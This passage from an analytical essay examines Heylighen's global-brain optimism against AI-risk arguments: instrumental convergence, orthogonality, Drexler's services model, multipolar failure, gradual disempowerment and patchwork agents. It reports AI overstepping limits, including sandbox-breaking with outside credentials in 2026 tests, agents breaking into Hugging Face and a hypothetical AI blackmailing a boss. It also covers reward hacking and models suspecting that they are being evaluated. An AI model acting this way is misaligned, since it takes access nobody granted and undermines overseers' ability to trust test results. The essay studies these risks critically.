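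Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. He also warned against expecting humanlike drives in machines, and he borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if the alien shared the artist's tastes. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on an inborn drive. He points out that people have no drive to fill out tax returns but do it to save themselves trouble. Tarsney cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A user's goal can be enough to give an AI reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, if the AI plans ahead and can act on its plans.

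Heylighen gives the example of a user who is about to be fired and asks an AI for help. The AI looks for incriminating evidence it can use to blackmail the user's boss. It seeks power over the boss because that would help with the task, not because it lusts for power.

Heylighen also grants that AI could acquire drives of its own. If agents could copy themselves with variations, the versions that spread best would multiply whether or not they were useful, and they might compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate. So his reassurance applies only as long as people keep selecting AI for usefulness.

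### Values learned from text

Heylighen disputes the orthogonality thesis, arguing that language models learn values and knowledge together. They learn by predicting human text, and the values of the people who wrote it affect which words come next. After "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "evil", because that is how people usually write about it. If someone asks for a system that maximizes paperclip production, the model will suggest machinery and materials, and Heylighen puts the probability that it will propose human flesh at zero.

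This is his best argument, and recent history supports it. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. But developers needed human text to build today's most capable systems, and training on that text also gave the systems a detailed knowledge of human values. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

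However, a model can know what people value without acting on it. Human text includes a lot of fraud, revenge and war, and a good predictor has to be able to continue a villain's speech. Heylighen himself wants guardrails, meaning training that makes a model refuse to help with things like bombs and blackmail. Developers wouldn't need guardrails if harmful answers were as improbable as his theory implies. Thorstad's question also tested only what a model says when someone asks it directly, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task that is scored at the end.

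### The frame problem

Heylighen also argues that an AI without such values couldn't be very intelligent anyway. His argument rests on the frame problem, which he takes to be the impossibility of examining every consequence that might be relevant to a decision. A chess game with about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A language model writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible answers, too many for any computer to ever compare.

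Experience and values lead people and language models straight to a few sensible options. According to Heylighen, an AI that cared only about paperclips would have nothing to narrow its options this way. It would have to list every obstacle to its plans in order to eliminate them all, including rust, termites and nesting birds. Replacing wood with metal to keep out the termites would then make the rust worse.

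The numbers are right, but chess is an awkward example for him. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and today's programs beat every human player, although they examine only a minute fraction of those sequences. They concentrate on promising moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are. A program can win by finding better moves than its opponent, even if they aren't the best possible. An AI seeking power would likewise only have to plan better than the people trying to stop it, who face just as many possibilities. So an AI could be dangerously competent even though uncomputability rules out a perfect optimizer.

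Heylighen acknowledges that chess programs use shortcuts, but argues that these tend to work only in narrow fields. He says the real world requires a general sense of what is relevant, which depends on values. But he defines values broadly, as systematic preferences. An agent does need preferences to know what to pay attention to, but they needn't be kind ones, since a burglar and a locksmith must notice much the same things about a locked door.

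As LessWrong's article points out, computing limits would count against orthogonality only if they made it practical to work out how to protect people but impractical to work out how to maximize paperclip production. Heylighen shows that current models learn human values and useful knowledge from the same text, but he doesn't rule out that later training could separate them.

### How current models behave

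Heylighen concedes that criminals will try to misuse actual AI systems, that users may get around the guardrails, and that a model may take unethical steps towards a harmless goal. He also accepts that reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole in its scoring without doing what its designers wanted, is a real problem. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on how high the top of the red block was, so it learned to stand the red block on end.

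Heylighen expects better training to deal with most of this, and notes that models have become better at moral reasoning as their general reasoning has improved. But reward hacking is a bigger problem for his theory than he acknowledges. He says a model chooses each step because it seems plausible by the standards it learned from people. Reinforcement learning changes those standards by strengthening whatever scored well, including cheating if it scores well.

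In 2026 tests, capable models sometimes overstepped their limits. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (November 2026). That drop supports Heylighen's confidence in training. But the UK AI Security Institute, in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), found that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. And the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face caused harm outside their test environment.

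None of these systems tried to take over the world, but they did take access that nobody had given them, as one would expect if assigned tasks can give an AI reasons to seek resources. The evidence doesn't show how far a more capable system would go. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that the philosophical critiques leave the safety concern in place but change what the evidence has to show.

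Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, is far more worried than Heylighen. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia ("'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...", November 2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

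If Christiano is right, Heylighen's premise that AI is selected for usefulness needs correcting, because developers select for measured usefulness. Heylighen explains very well why that matters. Teachers teach to the test when schools judge them by test scores, and researchers write more and worse papers when universities count publications. Christiano's figure of three years is one expert's judgment, and nobody can check it yet. But Heylighen is much too confident when he calls takeover scenarios "astronomically implausible", given what he concedes about imperfect measures and harmful intermediate steps.

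Heylighen's view of AI and values has also changed more than his conclusion has. In 2012 he argued that an AI could not acquire an adequate value system, which was one of his reasons for thinking that a solitary AI would never surpass humanity. He now argues that AI has learned human values from text, and that this makes it less likely to turn against us. The change is reasonable, since language models learned far more from text than his earlier theory allowed. He keeps part of the old view by calling these values "acquired preferences" that lack the bodily drives behind human values. But he has given up one of his reasons for thinking that a very capable AI was impossible, so his case for safety now depends much more on whether models reliably act on the values they have learned.

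## AI services, multipolar risks and the institute's influence

If AI systems act on the values they have learned, and none pulls far ahead of the rest, the world would look more like the one the Global Brain Institute expects, with intelligence spread across many people and machines. Such a world would not necessarily be good, but Heylighen is very optimistic about it.

### Return to Eden

In "Return to Eden? Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence" (2013), Heylighen predicts that within a few decades the global brain will have practical versions of four divine attributes: omniscience (knowing everything needed to solve our problems), omnipresence (being available anywhere at any time), omnipotence (supplying whatever people want for almost nothing) and omnibenevolence (trying to make as many people as possible as happy as possible).

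A sympathetic summary in HuffPost (2014) lists the technologies behind each promise. AI and online courses are supposed to bring omniscience, connected devices omnipresence, and robots and 3D printers omnipotence. Benevolence is the hardest to justify, even by the summary's own account. The argument for it is that people become less violent as they grow richer, better educated and more familiar with other cultures. That may be true of people, but it doesn't follow that a network of people and machines would aim at everyone's happiness. Without benevolence, the other three attributes would make the network more dangerous.

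Heylighen bases his own optimism on self-organization. In *The Global Brain*, he expects it to bring "ever lower conflict and friction". He offers this view to counter gloomy predictions, including those about superintelligent robots.

Heylighen does expect trouble on the way and names four dangers. In a hyperconnected world, one failure can set off a cascade of others. "Psychological parasites" can spread and make people lose touch with reality. A passive, unnatural way of life may cause people to lose some of their abilities, and changes that come too fast may provoke a conservative backlash. He thinks that nobody can predict the exact effects, but that precautions, including a "global immune system", may prevent the worst.

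Heylighen had already predicted a "computer immune system" in *The Global Superorganism* (2007), along with a worldwide consensus on values. The immune system comparison works well for computer viruses, which a distributed defense can learn to recognize and destroy, but less well for a company that lawfully replaces its staff with AI, because that company is a normal part of the organism. Heylighen treats all four dangers as disturbances on the way to utopia. He leaves out the possibility that the network keeps running smoothly for its owners, or for its machines, and gradually stops serving everyone else.

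### Many intelligences instead of one

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagine a less unified future in which humans, cyborgs, AI systems, organizations and perhaps augmented apes and dolphins live by many worldviews, which they can mix and revise. Fluid coalitions replace nation states. People who want to send astronauts to Mars contribute their own resources, and no government distributes tax money.

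Their main worry is fragility, because tight connections spread local failures and predictions based on the past stop working as change speeds up. They therefore want society to become "antifragile", Nassim Taleb's term for something that gains from shocks. Their example is evolution, in which most species have died out, but each failure did little harm to life as a whole and every success could spread. They also compare the strategy to a lost ship's crew sending out small boats in all directions, since one will probably find land even if some never return.

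This only works if each failure stays small. Veitas and Weinbaum themselves warn that one person with modest means can build a nuclear device or a lethal biological agent, and such a failure could end many of the other experiments too. They also expect technology to bring such abundance that nobody has to compete for resources. That is easier to imagine for humans, who can only eat so much, than for AI systems, which could find a use for almost any amount of energy and computing power. They acknowledge that they are not promising "a peaceful and safe world for every individual", only that intelligence will keep expanding, which would not comfort many people who worry about AI.

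### Drexler's AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, came to the idea of distributed superintelligence by another route. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he proposed comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model of advanced AI as a growing collection of task-focused services rather than one general agent. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, Drexler argues that a system could translate better than any human without having any plans for the world.

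Drexler accepts that AI could speed up its own development, but he doesn't think this requires an AI that rewrites itself. AI development consists of tasks such as designing, training, testing and upgrading systems, and developers can automate each task with a separate service. If one service finds a better training method, developers can use that method to train a better testing service, which finds faults sooner, so the next design is ready earlier. This loop could become very fast while people still guide and monitor it from outside. Eventually the services would include one that develops new services, and Drexler counts this ability to develop any capability as general intelligence.

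CAIS and the global brain are both distributed systems, but they differ in several ways:

| | Global brain | CAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | People, computers and the links between them | AI services, each with its own task |
| Role of people | Parts of the intelligence | Users, developers and overseers |
| Coordination | Self-organization, traces in a shared medium and markets | Deliberate design, with AI helping to build new services |
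| Main dangers | Cascading failures, psychological parasites, lost abilities and backlash | Bad actors, disruptive or addictive uses, and help with building dangerous agents |

Heylighen and Drexler differ most in the role they give people. Heylighen trusts the network because people are part of it, whereas Drexler trusts services because people can limit what each one does. Drexler also hopes that services will check each other, and argues that collusion between them is easy to disrupt.

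Critics objected that users would want general agents anyway, because even if a set of services may be just as good for the economy as a whole, someone who wants to get rich would pay a lot for an agent that can earn money with little supervision. Drexler answers that AI delivers value by delivering services, so a general agent offers nothing compelling that a good collection of services lacks. He also expects that by the time anyone builds a dangerous agent, the world will have superintelligent services that could help contain it. But he concedes that the same services could make such an agent easier to build, and that CAIS mitigates the control problem without solving it.

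So far, the critics have mostly been right. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that range from narrow automated workflows to general-purpose personal assistants. Developers also train one large general model and adapt it to many tasks, whereas many readers took Drexler to mean that they would train a new system from scratch for each task. But Tomašev and colleagues partly support Drexler. They argue that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialized agents.

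Drexler's model works better as a description of how people organize teams of agents. For example, Anthropic's team of Claude agents worked on a single safety problem, and people chose the problem and set the scoring rules, even though the agents were general-purpose models. The case of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face fits his model less well, because those agents coordinated despite being isolated from each other. Collusion may be easy to disrupt under the right conditions, but developers can't assume they have created them.

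### Harm without a villain

In a multipolar scenario, many powerful AI systems or their owners coexist and none controls the rest. This avoids a singleton, at least for a time, but Bostrom did not assume it would go well. In *Superintelligence* he compared human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, and then cars and tractors replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million in the early 1950s.

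In a 2021 essay, "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how such a future could end in extinction. Companies start using AI for management, and the ones that automate fastest beat the rest. They trade more and more with each other, forming what Critch calls a "production web". People can no longer follow what the companies are doing, but business is good, and any company that stopped would lose to a competitor. Eventually the web uses up things people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. No AI has to plan this. Critch calls it a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome is the same whichever agents carry out the steps, since another company replaces any that drops out.

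Self-organization as Heylighen models it wouldn't prevent this. In his model, a link grows stronger when an agent benefits from what arrives over it. Every deal in the production web benefits the companies that make it, so the rule would strengthen the links that cause the harm. Someone who loses their drinking water isn't a party to the deal, so their loss doesn't weaken the link.

Heylighen could reply that courts, journalists and protesters are part of the global brain too. In his theory, the lost water is a "challenge" that will travel through the network until it reaches someone who can deal with it. Societies have cleaned up a lot of pollution this way, but it depends on people being able to make others listen.

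### Losing the means to object

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could take those means away. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems need people's work. Most people have money to buy things like coffee because someone needs their labor. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

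If AI does the work, people's economic and political influence both weaken. Money no longer flows mainly to workers, and a state that taxes AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that insist on human oversight lose out to competitors that don't, and the winners can spend their profits on shaping policy and public opinion. In the milder scenario, people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse scenario, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

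Kulveit and colleagues point out that labor's share of US GDP stayed at around 60% for over a century. If they are right, that share should fall as AI takes over more of the work. But a fall wouldn't prove that AI caused it, and a small one would be very far from disempowerment.

The argument is a serious problem for Heylighen because he relies on the market to steer the global brain. *The Global Superorganism* describes the market as a distributed control system in which producers respond to demand and nobody has to be in charge. But demand comes from people who have money to spend. If AI systems or their owners did most of the spending, the market could keep organizing itself just as efficiently around their demand. Veitas and Weinbaum's coalitions have the same weakness, since people with nothing to contribute would have little say in which projects go ahead.

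Drexler is less worried about people giving up control. He argues that competition gives them little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, because they can ask it for options and then choose for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make better and faster decisions, which would put people who choose for themselves at a disadvantage. Each side is probably right about some decisions. A chief executive can keep the final say on a merger, but nobody can review millions of prices and purchases. Many small decisions like these can add up to a strategy that no human chose.

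*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that gradual scenarios share the assumption that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This could be wrong, because people who are losing their jobs and influence may resist while they still can. The conservative backlash that Heylighen lists as a danger would then be a useful brake. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to overcome such resistance, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

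### When agents form a patchwork

The next danger is closer to the institute's own subject. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack general intelligence. To write a financial analysis, for example, one agent could search for news and company filings, a second extract the figures, a third analyze the trends, and a fourth assign the work and combine the results.

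Developers mostly test one system at a time, so they might not notice what a group of agents can do. Those abilities could also grow suddenly if someone introduced a better program for dividing up the work. Agents might collude, even without exchanging messages, as pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market. With so many agents involved, it may be impossible to tell which one was responsible for a harm. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) addresses the same problem, the gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

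Tomašev and colleagues also consider a patchwork that hires people for narrow tasks while setting its own objectives. People could be part of such a network without influencing its goals, which challenges Heylighen's expectation that the global brain will have human goals because humans are among its parts.

The proposed remedy is a controlled market, separate from the open Internet. Every agent would have a registered legal owner, and before taking on a risky task it would pay a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous. An agent that filled a shared database with redundant material would pay a high fee. Overseers would watch for groups of agents turning into an "intelligence core". Tomašev and colleagues think such a system might be easier to govern than a single AI, because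 regulators can see transactions between agents more easily than they can understand what goes on inside one large model.

But many of these measures deliberately add friction, and Heylighen's theory is that competition removes friction. If he is right, agents without safeguards will be faster and cheaper, and will tend to win. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. But a central body would have to issue the certificates and enforce the rules, and they admit that powerful interests, or the patchwork itself, could capture that body.

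A discussion in P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain* accuses Bostrom of proposing control by a centralized elite instead of distributed mechanisms. Such an elite is a real risk, but that doesn't mean a distributed system needs no central authority.

### Schneider's global brain

Schneider's view is the closest to the institute's, since her global brain also includes people. Her premise is that some AI systems already far exceed humans in certain respects but have serious deficits in others. She argues that such systems will connect search engines, apps and devices into global networks. Her main example is Google's closely linked services. People join the network by exchanging data with it, which they can do with just a phone. She isn't sure that such a network exists yet, but expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue.

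A company or government might keep its global brain "leashed in", or the network might begin to pursue goals of its own. Schneider's "AI megasystem" control problem arises when services from different companies interact. Each company can correct its own chatbot, but none has the authority or ability to control the combined system. She compares testing single chatbots to studying one bird in order to explain a flock. Even experts may be unable to tell where one of these networks ends, so users may not know which networks are influencing them.

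Her evidence that AI systems might form factions and seek power is thin. She relies partly on an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment in which teams of AI players learned to hoard objects. The game rewarded winning, so it isn't surprising that they found ways to win. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence that agents can coordinate in ways their developers didn't intend, but those agents all came from one company. Her definition is also very broad, covering both networks that act autonomously and networks that an organization controls, which present quite different dangers.

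Schneider and Heylighen both describe self-organizing networks, but they disagree about what it means to be part of one. Schneider stresses "dissolvence", the loss of freedom that parts undergo when they form a larger whole, as cells do in a body. Heylighen's comparison with traffic rules doesn't remove this worry. Citizens can vote out a government that makes bad traffic rules, but the users of a commercial megasystem have no such power over its owner, and self-organization alone doesn't give it to them.

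### Borrowing or convergence

These researchers share several ideas with the institute, and some may have got those ideas from it. The reference lists in Schneider's article and the paper by Tomašev and colleagues provide some evidence.

Schneider cites a 1997 chapter by Heylighen and early work by Goertzel, but she doesn't mention the institute. She treats these works as examples of an older, "utopian" hypothesis whose supporters didn't anticipate problems with alignment, cybersecurity and social media bubbles. That criticism is less fair to Heylighen's later work, since by 2013 he was warning about cascading failures and psychological parasites. Schneider uses his early work mainly as a contrast to her own account, which begins with H. G. Wells's *World Brain* (1938) and draws heavily on Bostrom and on complexity theory.

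Tomašev and colleagues don't cite Heylighen. They name Drexler's services model as a precedent and cite a 2019 paper on decentralized AI that Goertzel co-wrote. Some of the institute's ideas could have reached them through Goertzel, but a single citation is weak evidence of that. A shared background explains the resemblance at least as well. For example, Tomašev and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's 1962 work on complex systems, as do Veitas and Weinbaum.

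Two reference lists can't show whether the institute influenced Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, or Drexler, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues. But they could plausibly have reached their views without it. Drexler reasons from how engineers develop software, and Kulveit and colleagues from the incentives of companies and states. In one case the influence ran the other way, since Veitas and Weinbaum cite Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, published six years before his report on AI services. The similar views therefore look more likely to have arisen independently than through borrowing, though the evidence is limited.

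Heylighen is widely cited. On his home page, he reports more than 14,000 citations and an H-index of 59, which means that 59 of his publications have at least 59 citations each. But these figures cover all his work, so they don't measure his influence on AI risk research. The institute also has readers in other fields, such as education, where PESA Agora published an editorial about it in 2019.
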